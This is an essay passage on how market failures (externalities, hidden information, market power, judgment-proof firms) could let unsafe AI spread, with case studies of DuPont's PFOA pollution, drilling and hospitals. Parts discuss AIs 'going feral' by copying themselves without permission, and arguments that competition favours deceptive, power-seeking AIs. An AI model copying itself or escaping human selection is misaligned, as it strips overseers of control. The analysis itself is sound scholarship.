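Economists have proved that if a market meets certain conditions, and everyone has made all the trades they want at the going prices, no further change could make anyone better off without making somebody else worse off. They call such an outcome efficient, and they call the result the first welfare theorem. Ely and Szentes note that the theorem holds even for "wildly mis-aligned and self-interested agents", so in theory it covers selfish machines as well as selfish people.

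An efficient outcome can still be cruel. If one person owned all the bread in a village, leaving everyone else hungry could be efficient, because feeding them would leave the owner with less. The theorem rules out waste, but it doesn't rule out poverty. It is still useful for finding out what has gone wrong in a market. The university lecture *GE Analysis* (2025) explains that if a market is wasteful, at least one of the theorem's conditions must have failed.

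### Four conditions

Deals must have no externalities, which are effects on people outside the deal. Suppose an AI agent plans routes for a parcel company and discovers that vans save four minutes by driving past a primary school at half past eight. Customers get their parcels sooner, the company wins orders, and its rivals copy the route. Competition spreads the danger because the children's parents are not party to any of these deals.

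Buyers must know what they are buying. Suppose a shopkeeper hires a coding agent to build her website, and the agent leaves her customers' card numbers unprotected because that is quicker. She can't tell the site from a safe one, so she chooses the cheapest agent again next time. *The Invisible Hand and Modern Welfare Economics* (Stiglitz, 1991) reviews a theorem, proved by Stiglitz and Bruce Greenwald, that markets are generally inefficient when people have imperfect information and can't insure against every risk. A later survey by Stiglitz and Kosenko describes how such work overturned the presumption that competitive markets are efficient.

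Buyers can make up for some of what they don't know by relying on a seller's need to protect its reputation, or on expert advice. The shopkeeper could pay a programmer to check the site. But Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, argues that AI agents disrupt the way people rely on experts' understanding. The programmer is less help if he doesn't understand the agent's code either.

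Competition works only if nobody has market power, which is the ability to influence the price. An agent that bought every portable generator in a town just before a storm would have market power, and so would a group of pricing agents that learned to keep their prices high together.

Finally, the law must enforce property rights. An agent that rents computers with stolen card numbers has almost no costs, so it can charge less than an honest rival. If the police never trace it, competition drives the honest agent out of business.

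No real market meets all four conditions, yet most people can buy decent bread. In practice, it matters a lot whether a small failure does only small harm. Ely and Szentes's model is alarming because a tiny failure of the condition that buyers know what they are buying leads to the worst possible outcome.

### Machines that make machines

Ely and Szentes imagined an economy in which machines use a fixed supply of electricity to make goods for people and to make more machines. Each machine runs software with a fixed number, *h*. The first *h* units of the machine's output become new machines with the same software, and the rest goes to people. Firms buy machines at market prices and choose how much electricity to give them, so they can unplug any machine. The machines could be robots that build robots or, in simplified form, AI systems that help train later ones.

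In the efficient outcome, each machine makes exactly one new machine, to replace itself. Suppose, for example, that a machine makes three units of output in each round of production. One unit replaces the machine and the other two go to people. Each unit sells for $1, and the machine uses $2 of electricity. The firm spends $3 on the machine and its electricity and receives $3 for the new machine and the goods, so it breaks even, as firms do in perfect competition.

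Now suppose a copying error alters the software in a few machines, so that each makes 1.01 copies of itself and leaves 1.99 units for people. These machines don't want wealth or power. They multiply only because their software makes more copies, whereas Omohundro's chess robot gathers resources because it can use them to win games.

**If buyers can read the software**, they can refuse to pay for faulty machines. A firm that runs one then earns $1.99 from the goods and nothing from the copies, and spends $2 on electricity. It loses a cent, so it switches the machine off, and the faulty software dies out. Prices must also reflect what buyers read. If faulty copies sold for the same price as good ones, the firm would still break even and have no reason to switch the machine off.

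**If buyers can't tell machines apart**, all machines sell for the same price and get the same electricity. The faulty ones then increase by 1 per cent in each round, while the ordinary ones only replace themselves. Ely and Szentes proved that the economy has only one outcome that a few altered machines can't upset. In that outcome, so many machines share the electricity that each can make only one unit of output, which it uses to replace itself, leaving nothing for people.

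**Suppose buyers see only noisy signs** of how many copies a machine made, with an error of at most 0.1. An ordinary machine, which makes one copy, then gives a reading between 0.9 and 1.1, so any reading above 1.1 proves that the machine is faulty. Suppose too that buyers destroy all the copies made by a machine they catch, which is the harshest penalty the model allows.

Suppose a faulty machine makes *d* extra copies. Buyers catch it only if the error is within *d* of its upper limit. Errors become less common towards that limit, so halving *d* halves the range of errors buyers can catch and leaves only the rarest ones in it. The chance of being caught therefore falls to about a quarter, while the gain in copies falls only by half.

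If errors become rarer at a steady rate towards the limit of 0.1, the chance of being caught is 50*d*². The table compares this penalty with the gain, using the same invented numbers. The gain minus the penalty is almost exactly the growth in each round.

| Extra copies (*d*) | Gain | Penalty (50*d*²) | Growth per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.005 | +0.005 |
| 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.020 | about 0 |
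| 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.125 | −0.075 |

Buyers therefore eliminate only the machines with large faults, and those with small faults spread. Better measurement only makes the faults that spread smaller. If the largest error were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the penalty would be 5,000*d*². A machine with a *d* of 0.01 would lose half its copies and soon disappear. But one with a *d* of 0.0001 would gain 0.0001 and lose only 0.00005, so it would still spread. Ely and Szentes proved that unless the signs are perfectly accurate, the only stable outcome is again the one that leaves people with nothing.

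### How much should the result worry anyone?

The proof identifies which outcomes are stable, but not how long they take to reach. At the fastest growth in the table, 0.5 per cent a round, faulty machines would need about 1,850 rounds to go from one machine in a million to one in a hundred. That is about five years if a round takes a day, and 1,850 years if it takes a year. Better measurement doesn't change the theorem's conclusion, but it could give people much longer to notice the problem. With errors ten times smaller, even the fastest-growing fault would spread a hundred times more slowly, so the same increase would take about 184,000 rounds, or 500 years at one round a day.

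The result also depends on errors becoming gradually less likely, down to zero, as they approach their maximum size. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would catch a machine with a *d* of 0.01 5 per cent of the time. That 5 per cent loss would outweigh the 1 per cent gain, and every small fault would die out in the same way. Real measurement errors usually do follow the gradual pattern, so Ely and Szentes's assumption is reasonable.

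The model has no regulator, but one could destroy the copies of every machine with a reading above 1.05. Ordinary machines would then lose 12.5 per cent of their copies, and machines with a *d* of 0.01 would lose 18 per cent. This difference is much larger than the 1 per cent gain, so the faulty software would die out. Private buyers would not enforce such a rule, because nearly all the machines with a reading of 1.06 are good, and a buyer who refused them would leave a bargain for someone else. People would have to give up some goods to replace the ordinary machines that the regulator destroyed.

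Nobody in the model can correct the software either. A real developer can retrain an AI, send a correction to every copy, or recall a whole version. If 1,000 machines were faulty and *d* were 0.01, buyers would catch about five in each round. In the model they destroy only the copies of those five, but a developer that traced the error could withdraw all 1,000. This would be much harder if every machine had a slightly different fault, or if owners had altered the software.

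In October 2023 the blog Marginal Revolution suggested other changes to an earlier draft by Ely and Szentes. One was to let costs rise as machines multiply, which would make it harder for them to keep reproducing. Another was to offer the machines better contracts, instead of only destroying those that buyers catch. A contract might work on an AI that responds to rewards, but it wouldn't affect a machine whose software makes 1.01 copies whatever happens.

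The most important assumption is that software determines how many copies a machine makes. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue that people choose which AIs to copy, as breeders choose which dogs to mate. They were answering Hendrycks, who had argued less formally in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition would favour deceptive and power-seeking AIs. Natural selection often produces selfish animals, but breeders have produced many gentle dogs by not letting aggressive ones reproduce. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to weed out selfish AIs in the same way.

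They admit that developers understand AI systems much less well than engineers understand aircraft. But breeders understood even less for most of history, and sometimes produced something harmful by accident, such as a poisonous variety of potato. Ely and Szentes's model suggests that such breeding is best at removing obvious faults. A breeder will notice a dog that bites, but might miss one that is slightly more aggressive than its parents. Breeders still decide how many puppies to raise, though, whereas people in the model have lost that kind of control over machines.

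AI companies are closer to the breeder, since they decide which models to release and how many copies to run. They would move closer to the model if AI systems did more of the work of building their successors, or copied themselves without permission. Boudry and Friederich call such unauthorised copying "going feral", and agree with Hendrycks that it could be a grave danger. Biologists have begun to study the possibility. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) describes a paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* which argues that an era of "evolvable AI" is beginning. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry calls the paper, by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, important.

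Ely and Szentes's result is therefore a poor forecast, but it is a good reason not to rely on prices alone. Prices can remove AIs that buyers recognise as faulty, but someone other than the buyers has to look for faults too small for any one buyer to care about.

### Parties with too little to lose

Courts can repair some of these failures by making people pay for the harm they do to outsiders, but they can't collect money that somebody doesn't have. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines how this affects people's behaviour. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that does $100,000 of harm to others just like one that does $30,000 of harm, since he loses everything in both cases. Lawyers call such a person judgment-proof.

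Shavell also described an electricity company with assets of $100 million that is considering building a nuclear power station. An accident could cost other people billions, but the company could lose at most $100 million. The company may therefore build a power station that is too dangerous to be worth having, and then spend too little on making it safe.

In Shavell's model, a party with few enough assets takes no care to avoid causing harm. An AI agent that owns nothing is the extreme case, because it has nothing to pay damages with. The law can deal with this by making the agent's owner pay, as it often makes employers pay for harm their employees do. If the owner is a large bank, it has plenty to lose and so a strong reason to control the agent.

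A small company may have much less to lose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company with assets of $50,000 uses an AI agent to run the boilers in blocks of flats. The agent has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing an explosion that does $5 million of damage. Careful testing would cost $10,000 a year and reduce that chance to 0.2 per cent.

| Average cost per year | Without testing | With testing | Saving |
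|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to residents | $50,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Damages the company pays | $500 | $100 | $400 |

Testing would save residents four times its cost, but the company doesn't test because it would spend $10,000 to save itself $400. It would also take the job for a profit of $20,000 a year, even though the average harm is more than twice that. A rival with $10 million would test, because it would have to pay for any explosion in full. It would then have to charge more, and might lose the contract to the smaller company. In this way, competition can move dangerous work to the firms least able to pay for accidents.

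Whether testing is worth the money depends somewhat on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for any accident it causes, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it failed to take proper care, so testing would free it from liability. In the example, a company would need assets of at least $1.25 million for testing to save it money under strict liability, but only $1 million under negligence. Both figures are well below the $5 million of damage, but far above what the small company has.

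Lawmakers could require the company to insure itself against the full $5 million. If the insurer can check whether the company tests its agent, it will charge about $50,000 a year without testing and $10,000 with it, and the company will test. If the insurer can't check, it has to charge the same either way, and the company has no reason to test because the insurer pays for everything. Compulsory insurance could then make matters worse, since a company without insurance at least risks its own assets. Shavell again found that the effect on care depends on what insurers can observe in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005). An insurer that can't judge an AI agent's safety is in much the same position as Ely and Szentes's buyers.

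The 1986 paper discusses several other remedies, and each has a drawback when the danger comes from an AI agent:

- A minimum level of assets would keep out companies that can't pay for an accident. It would also keep out careful ones. Shavell imagines a chemical plant whose accidents cost $100,000 on average but could cost millions. Some firms could easily afford the average cost but not the millions.
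- Liability could extend to somebody richer, such as a parent company or, in this case, the AI's developer. Shavell thought this would reduce risk only as far as the richer party could control what happened. A developer has little control over a free model once somebody has downloaded it.
- A regulator could simply order the company to test its agent. But the regulator has to know which tests work, and a company that passes them still doesn't pay for the remaining harm. It may therefore take on too much dangerous work.
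- Criminal penalties may deter people who have no money to lose. Prison could frighten the company's directors into testing the agent, though it would not affect the agent itself.

### When buyers want the harm

Some buyers know what an AI will do and want it because it harms somebody else. A hotel owner might look for an agent that writes convincing fake bad reviews of the hotel next door. If several companies sell such agents, competition will make them cheaper and more convincing. Being able to read the software would only help the hotel owner choose the best one. A seller with a reputation for keeping promises could even charge more, because buyers of fake reviews also value reliability.

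Breeding has the same limitation. Boudry and Friederich point out that breeders made some dogs gentle and others vicious, depending on what they wanted. An army might likewise select the AIs that are best at killing. These AIs would be as much under human control as a gentle dog is, so Boudry and Friederich warn against treating "domesticated" as another word for "safe".

Lower prices can also make harmful acts profitable. Suppose a fraudster takes in an average of 50 cents from each phone call. If he has to pay a person $1 to make the call, he loses money. If an AI agent can make it for 5 cents, he earns 45 cents a call and can profit by ordering a million of them. A single company that controlled all such agents and charged honest businesses and the fraudster 60 cents a call would prevent the fraud without intending to. Competition among several companies would lower the price for both.

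Buyers may even choose something that is bad for them. Marginal Revolution's *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* (2026) starts with women who prefer unfaithful men. If their sons inherit their fathers' habits and have many children, the preference can survive even though it makes the women unhappy. The post asks whether something similar applies to AI models, since people's choices help determine which models spread. An AI companion that flatters its users might sell better than one that tells them to see a doctor.

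Air travel shows that competition can improve safety when buyers want it. According to Boudry and Friederich, airlines compete on their safety records, and regulation also helped make flying safer. They add that the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. But people who buy plane tickets are usually buying them for themselves. The people the fraudster's agent telephones are not its customers, so they can't take their business elsewhere. They have to rely on the law, and suing the fraudster won't help them much if he has already spent the money.

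## Do firms give up safety when it pays?

Ordinary companies want money, have reputations to protect and can be taken to court, so their record is good evidence of how well markets and courts restrain a seller that cares mainly about profit. Economists studying chemical plants, oil fields, nursing homes and airlines have found that some firms cut safety when others bear most of the harm. This evidence applies most directly to companies that sell AI or use AI agents, and to the agents themselves only if they respond to the same incentives.

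### DuPont and the tap water

*Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) draws on thousands of internal documents that lawsuits forced the chemical company DuPont to hand over. From 1951 to 2013, DuPont's plant in West Virginia used a chemical called PFOA to make Teflon. PFOA does not break down in the environment and builds up in human blood. By 2003 the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of it into the Ohio River, landfills and the air.

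DuPont learned that PFOA was dangerous long before its neighbours did. In the early 1960s its chief toxicologist found that the chemical enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, reported that unborn rats exposed to PFOA had developed eye and nostril defects. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven pregnant women who worked with PFOA, and two of the babies had eye and nostril defects. The company moved its female workers out of the unit but didn't alert the authorities or the people living nearby.

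In 1984 DuPont sent employees to quietly collect tap water from their own homes and from public fountains, and the samples contained PFOA. That May the heads of its business units met to decide whether to stop using PFOA, keep using it but reduce the emissions, or carry on as before. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop, but they chose to carry on, and DuPont more than doubled production.

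Stopping would have put at risk profits that Shapira and Zingales valued at about $1.1 billion in 1984, but reducing the emissions was cheap. A memo from the meeting estimated that an incinerator would cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, which Shapira and Zingales converted into a single cost of $18.8 million in 1984. They put the harm to DuPont's neighbours at $369 million at least, counting only six diseases among the 70,000 most exposed people. The incinerator would have prevented much of this harm and cost about a twentieth as much.

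### The chance of being caught

DuPont was certain to save $18.8 million by not building the incinerator, but it would pay penalties only if somebody discovered the pollution. Shapira and Zingales assumed that the executives foresaw every penalty up to 2017. They worked out what those penalties were worth in 1984, using an interest rate of 9.8 per cent, the return on short-term US government debt at the time. At that rate, a company could cover a dollar due in 2017 by setting aside less than five cents in 1984.

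The table repeats the calculation for each payment. It leaves out DuPont's settlement with the farming family whose lawsuit first exposed the pollution, because the amount is secret.

| Year | Payment | Amount | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | State fine | $0.2 million | $0.1 million |
| 2005 | Settlement over drinking water | $107 million | $15.0 million |
| 2005 | Health study and medical monitoring | $350 million | $49.1 million |
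| 2005 | Federal penalty for withholding information | $16.5 million | $2.3 million |
| 2017 | Settlement of about 3,500 personal lawsuits | $670 million | $30.6 million |
| | **Total** | **$1,144 million** | **$97 million** |

Shapira and Zingales round the total to $100 million. If the executives put the chance of being caught at 10 per cent, the expected penalty was about $10 million and the incinerator was not worth its cost to shareholders. At 30 per cent, the expected penalty was about $30 million and they should have built it. Building and not building are equally good for shareholders when the chance is 18.8/97, or about 19 per cent.

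This threshold depends on several assumptions. For example, the incinerator would have cost roughly $18.8 million if DuPont had run it forever, but the company stopped using PFOA in 2013. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Incinerator | Penalties | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $18.8 million | $97 million | 19% |
| Incinerator runs only until 2013 | $15 million | $97 million | 16% |
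| DuPont pays another $1 billion in 2026 | $18.8 million | $117 million | 16% |
| Interest rate of 13.5%, as on ten-year government debt in May 1984 | $11.8 million | $43 million | 27% |
| Health study and monitoring left out | $18.8 million | $48 million | 39% |
| DuPont pays all the penalties in 1984, less expected inflation of 4.2% a year | $18.8 million | $372 million | 5% |

The last row shows how much the delay mattered. If DuPont had expected to pay immediately, even a 6 per cent chance of being caught would have justified the incinerator. By contrast, an extra billion dollars in 2026 hardly changes the result.

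Nobody knows what chance of being caught the executives had in mind, or whether they calculated one. Shapira and Zingales argue that it was probably below 19 per cent, because DuPont was caught only after a series of unlikely events. The farmers, whose cattle had died, found a lawyer through a family connection, and he happened to specialise in defending chemical companies. DuPont's staff, including one of its own lawyers, wrote frankly about PFOA in e-mails without realising that a court could obtain them. West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let people claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. The winning lawyers used settlement money to pay residents $400 each for a blood test and an interview, which produced a health study of about 65,000 people. If each event had an independent 50 per cent chance, all four would happen about 6 per cent of the time (0.5<sup>4</sup>).

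That figure is the chance of only one sequence of events that could have exposed DuPont. A scientist might also have tested the river, or an employee might have gone to a newspaper. But official figures also suggest that companies seldom got caught. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered companies an amnesty if they reported chemical risks they had withheld. It received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years.

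The executives may also have underestimated the danger. The 1984 memo recorded a consensus that low, long-term exposure was not a health hazard. Shapira and Zingales reply that the memo left out important findings, and that DuPont later avoided learning more. In 1991, when its scientists asked for money to study the effects of exposure, the company decided to "do the study after we are sued".

DuPont is a single company, and Shapira and Zingales could study its documents only because it was caught, so the case can't show how often firms behave this way. They chose DuPont partly because it had an excellent reputation and plenty of money for safety, so under most theories it should have behaved well. Teflon was also a very profitable trademarked product, so DuPont could easily have afforded the incinerator.

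### When a parent company need not pay

Establishing a cause requires comparing similar firms with different incentives. Akey and Appel (2020) made such a comparison in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, using the 1998 US Supreme Court ruling in *United States v. Bestfoods*. The ruling concerned whether a parent company must pay to clean up land that its subsidiary polluted when the subsidiary can't pay.

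American law generally protects parent companies from their subsidiaries' debts. But before 1998, federal courts in some regions made a parent pay to clean up a subsidiary's pollution if it controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the power to. Courts in other regions made it pay only in rare cases, such as fraud. The Supreme Court then ruled that a parent had to pay only in those rare cases or if it had run the polluting plant itself.

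Cleaning up one of the country's most toxic sites costs $43 million on average. Suppose a subsidiary with $10 million in assets causes damage of that size. In the stricter regions, its parent might have had to pay the remaining $33 million before the ruling, but afterwards it could usually avoid paying. The parent therefore has the same weak incentive to prevent damage as Shavell's judgment-proof party, even if it is rich.

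Akey and Appel studied plants that reported their toxic emissions to the EPA between 1994 and 2003. The plants belonged to 6,953 parent companies, which averaged 2.8 plants each. About half were in regions where the ruling had reduced parents' liability, and the rest were in regions where little had changed. They compared how emissions changed in the two groups, looking at plants with the same parent and at plants that used the same chemicals. A recession or a new rule about one chemical would affect both groups, so it should not distort the comparison.

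In the five years after the ruling, plants in the affected regions released 5 to 9 per cent more toxic waste into the ground than plants elsewhere. Changes to production that reduced pollution, such as modifying equipment, fell by 15 to 17 per cent. Output and employment did not change measurably, so the plants seem to have polluted more because they took less care, not because they produced more. The increase was concentrated among subsidiaries in poor financial health, which were most likely to leave a cleanup bill unpaid.

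The plants reported their own emissions, which is the main weakness of the data. But the law punished false reports rather than high emissions, and an EPA audit found that plants' figures were within 3 per cent of the inspectors' in most industries. The result also comes from a minority of plants, because nearly 85 per cent of the records show no ground emissions. The study measures pounds of waste rather than illness, and an extra pound does far more harm in some places than in others.

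A rise of 5 to 9 per cent is much smaller than one might expect from the DuPont case. Most plants behaved the same whether or not their parent companies might have to pay for a future cleanup, perhaps because other environmental laws still applied. But the ruling changed only who paid after a subsidiary ran out of money. A change in the chance of being caught might have had a larger effect.

### Small drillers and old wells

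In 2001 Texas changed its law in the opposite direction, requiring oil and gas companies to carry insurance against environmental damage that exceeded their own assets. Many drillers were small firms with only a few wells, and until then they could escape the cost of contaminated groundwater by going bankrupt.

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used state records to compare drillers before and after the new rule applied to them. Firms had to comply when they renewed their annual licences, and the state had assigned the renewal months, so they could not delay the cost by choosing a later one. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers based each driller's premium on its safety record and its ability to pay for damage, so careless firms paid more.

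Small drillers then broke water-protection rules noticeably less often, while large drillers' record hardly changed. Some of the improvement came from better practices, but many small drillers also cut production, and those with the worst records left the industry. Boomhower found that most of this production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Some high-cost production that may have done more harm than good stopped altogether.

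This is good evidence that small firms had been taking risks because they could leave other people to pay. The large drillers are a useful comparison because a general change in inspections or oil prices would probably have affected them too. But the number of recorded violations depends on what inspectors look for, and it leaves out leaks that nobody notices. Insurers in Texas could also see some of each driller's record, and compulsory insurance encourages care only if insurers have that kind of information.

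Large companies can avoid such costs by selling their risky assets to small ones. An oil or gas well, for example, should be sealed when it stops producing, because an open well can contaminate groundwater and leak methane. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* estimates that sealing a well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, and that the United States has 2.1 million abandoned and unsealed wells. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, found that American wells change hands often, and that low-revenue wells are especially likely to go to low-revenue firms.

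Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old well will earn another $25,000 and then cost $100,000 to seal. A large company that keeps it loses $75,000. A small firm with $10,000 in assets can collect the $25,000, pay it out to its owners and then go bankrupt, which leaves the owners $15,000 ahead even after they lose the firm's $10,000. Both sides benefit if the large company gives the well to the small one, and the large company might even pay the small one to take it. The public then has to pay to seal the well or live with the leaks.

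The Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026) describes a study of oil and gas wells in California, Texas, Colorado and Pennsylvania from 1992 to 2023. A typical well changed hands every 13 years, and wells that had recently changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to be sealed than others.

Small firms may be able to run old wells more cheaply, which could innocently explain some of these sales and also be a good reason to keep a well open longer. Transferred wells may also have differed from the others in ways the records don't show. So the study shows that wells often end up with the firms least likely to seal them, but not that the sellers intended this. A company could place a dangerous AI agent in a small, poorly funded firm in the same way.

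### Debt and ownership

A shortage of money can also reduce safety in a firm that pays for its own accidents. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw combined US government data on workplace injuries with companies' accounts. They found that injury rates were higher in firms with more debt, rose when cash flow fell unexpectedly, and fell after a windfall. A firm with a loan due can easily postpone repairs and training, because an unguarded machine is unlikely to injure anyone in a given month.

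Cohn and Wardlaw also found that firms with more injuries were worth substantially less to their shareholders. This suggests that firms short of cash were putting off safety spending that would have paid for itself later, so a firm can neglect safety even when doing so loses money in the long run. The injury data may be incomplete, because employers record injuries themselves and may leave some out. Badly managed firms may also have both more debt and more accidents, so Cohn and Wardlaw also looked at changes in cash flow that had little to do with how well a firm was managed.

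Ownership can also matter. Private equity funds buy companies, often with borrowed money, and usually try to sell them at a profit within a few years. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (2024), Atul Gupta and colleagues studied what happened to patients when these funds bought American nursing homes. They used the records of short-stay patients covered by Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people.

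A simple comparison of death rates would mislead, because homes owned by private equity took in healthier patients. The researchers therefore used the fact that people tend to choose a nearby home, so two similar patients may end up in different kinds of home just because of where they live. They found that going to a home owned by private equity raised the chance of dying during the stay or in the following 90 days by about 11 per cent. If 100 patients in a group would have died in other homes, about 111 would have died in homes owned by private equity. Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards also fell, which may explain some of the extra deaths.

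The method works only if living near a private equity home has no other connection with a patient's health. It also measures the effect only on patients whose choice of home depended on distance, and the effect could differ for others. But the result is important because these patients were customers. Their families could in theory have taken them elsewhere, but a family can't easily know that a frail relative would have lived longer with more nurses on duty.

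### Do investors punish unsafe firms?

Share prices provide the main evidence on the other side. If investors expect an accident to cost a company future sales, its shares should fall as soon as the news breaks. Economists measure the loss by comparing the company's shares with the market over the same few days. If shares in a $10 billion company fall by 3 per cent while the market falls by 1 per cent, they attribute about $200 million of the loss to the accident.

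Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman used this method in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (1985). They found that makers of recalled drugs and cars lost much more in market value than it cost to replace or repair the products. The rest of the loss presumably reflected lawsuits and lost customers, as Klein and Leffler's theory of reputation would predict. Competitors' shares also fell, which is less encouraging because a careful firm gains less from its care if customers distrust the whole industry.

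In 1988, George Hoffer, Stephen Pruitt and Robert Reilly challenged the result for cars. After correcting what they regarded as problems with the data, they found little evidence that recalls caused significant losses for car makers or their rivals. The dispute is partly about how much investors learn from a recall announcement. Many recalls are for minor faults. Some reach the news before the official announcement, so a study that measures only from the announcement can miss an earlier fall in the share price. A few dramatic cases may also account for a large average loss.

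Air crashes are harder to overlook. In *Crisis in the Cockpit?* (1989), Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney separated crashes that were the airline's fault from those that were not. Shares fell significantly only when the airline was at fault. Investors therefore seem to have distinguished carelessness from bad luck, and a firm's reputation can reward care only if people make that distinction. Part of the loss came from higher insurance premiums, so passengers' reactions don't explain all of it.

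Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman found a smaller penalty in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (1988). An airline lost about 1 per cent of its market value after a serious accident, far less than the accident cost society. Passengers hardly reacted to crashes before the US government stopped controlling fares and routes in the late 1970s, and there was only weak evidence that they reacted more strongly once it had. Airlines also have insurance and face strict safety rules, so their good safety record doesn't show that fear of losing passengers would be enough to keep them safe.

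Investors can also reward a firm for being able to avoid paying for harm. Akey and Appel found that shares of the most affected parent companies gained about 1 per cent relative to the market around the time that lawyers argued the Bestfoods case before the Supreme Court. Shapira and Zingales cite a survey by the economist Jonathan Karpoff, which found that companies lose little reputation by harming third parties, such as a plant's neighbours, but more by mistreating people they do business with. Shoppers may think badly of a company that pollutes a distant river, but the pollution doesn't make the products they buy any worse.

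The managers responsible may suffer even less than the company. Shapira and Zingales traced the 29 people who sat on DuPont's board in 1984. By 2003, when the press began to give PFOA serious attention, 19 of them had died or retired, and the press didn't associate the other ten with the pollution.

### Which harms do firms avoid?

Firms take the most care without prompting when a harm happens quickly, people can easily trace it to the firm, and the victims are customers who can leave. An air crash caused by poor maintenance meets all these conditions. PFOA in tap water met none of them, because the illnesses took years to appear, had other possible causes and affected people who had never heard of the chemical. Shapira and Zingales similarly argue that reputation restrains firms when harms are immediate, concentrated and certain, but not when they are delayed, spread out and uncertain.

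Customers are not always safe, however. Nursing home patients were customers, but neither they nor their families could easily tell how good the care was. Workers are somewhere in between. They can see some dangers and may leave or sue. DuPont set strict limits on its employees' exposure to PFOA, while the 1984 memo included no such limit for the company's neighbours. But Cohn and Wardlaw's results show that an employer short of cash may still let injuries rise.

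Making a harm visible is also not enough to prevent it. Texas inspectors had recorded small drillers' violations for years before the insurance law, but violations fell noticeably only when drillers had to pay for their risks in advance. Publicity still helps where someone can act on it. Shapira and Zingales suggested in an early draft that a strong local press restrains companies. Other researchers then tested this and found more corporate misconduct in places where the local newspaper had closed.

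A company that sells AI agents has a strong reason to fix one that books the wrong flights, because travellers will complain the same day. It has much less reason to fix one that leaves strangers' medical records exposed, since those people may not discover the leak for years, or ever learn which company's agent caused it.

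## Does more competition make firms less safe?

DuPont's Teflon business was so profitable that pressure from rivals can't explain why the company went without its incinerator. A firm may neglect safety simply because it wants more money. To find out whether competition also makes firms less safe, economists need cases in which competition changed while firms' desire for money stayed the same.

A new rival could make a firm more or less safe. It gives dissatisfied customers somewhere else to go, so the firm loses more by serving them badly. But it may also force prices down, which leaves the firm with less money for safety and less reason to protect its reputation, because it can't charge as much extra for a good one.

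### English hospitals

The British government twice introduced competition between England's public hospitals, under different rules each time. National Health Service (NHS) patients paid nothing for treatment in either period.

The first attempt began in 1991. Local health authorities and some family doctors received budgets to buy hospital care for their patients, and hospitals competed for annual contracts. The buyers had little money to spare and could compare prices, but the government did not publish hospitals' death rates until 1999. Patients cared more about quality than price, but they couldn't easily switch to another buyer.

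Propper, Burgess and Green (2000), in *Does Competition between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?*, compared about 200 hospital trusts, the organisations that run NHS hospitals. They measured quality by the share of emergency heart-attack patients aged 50 and over who died in hospital within 30 days, averaged over three years from 1995 to 1998. One of their measures of competition was the number of trusts within 30 minutes' drive, relative to the area's population.

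On average, 19 per cent of these patients died. After adjusting for differences between patients and hospitals, trusts at the 75th percentile for competition had about nine more deaths per 1,000 patients than trusts at the 25th percentile.

Comparing different places at one time can mislead, because inner cities have more hospitals and also poorer, sicker people. Propper and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, local unemployment and other factors, but still called their results preliminary. A second study, *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2003), makes those results more credible. It used data from 1991 to 1999, during which the government promoted competition, then played it down and finally discouraged it, and it also found that competition was associated with worse care.

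In 2006 the government tried again, this time setting a fixed price for each procedure and requiring family doctors to offer patients a choice of five hospitals. An online booking system showed waiting times, and from 2007 a government website also gave death rates.

*Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2010) compared 162 hospitals in 2003 and 2007. The reform applied everywhere, but it mattered more in a city with several hospitals than in a country town with one, so the paper tested whether death rates fell more where patients had more hospitals to choose from.

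They measured the concentration of each local market by squaring every hospital's percentage share of patients and adding up the squares. A market with one hospital scores 10,000, and a market with four hospitals of equal share scores 2,500. But a very good hospital may attract most of the local patients and look like a monopoly. To avoid confusing cause and effect, they used the shares they would expect from facts such as how far patients lived from each hospital, instead of the actual shares.

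After the reform, a 10 per cent lower concentration score reduced deaths among heart-attack patients by 2.46 per cent. At the average rate of 132 deaths per 1,000 patients, that is about three fewer deaths. Patients in more competitive areas also went home sooner, and their hospitals spent no more. Before the reform, death rates had been higher in the more competitive areas. The researchers found no effect when they ran the same test on 2001 and 2003, both before the reform, so death rates in more and less competitive areas don't seem to have been diverging already.

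The result is puzzling because heart-attack patients don't choose their hospital. Ambulances take them to the nearest one. Gaynor and colleagues treat heart-attack deaths as a sign of how well a hospital is run overall. A manager who wants to attract hip-replacement patients might improve the nursing and equipment that heart patients also depend on, but the study doesn't show this happening.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. Without adjustments for changes in patients and staff, the estimated reduction in heart-attack deaths in hospital shrinks from 2.46 to about 1.1 per cent, which could be due to chance, but the reduction in deaths from all causes remains statistically significant. Bevan and Skellern (2011) reviewed the evidence from both periods in *Does competition between hospitals improve clinical quality?* and questioned whether it supported the government's proposals.

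### Why the effect reversed

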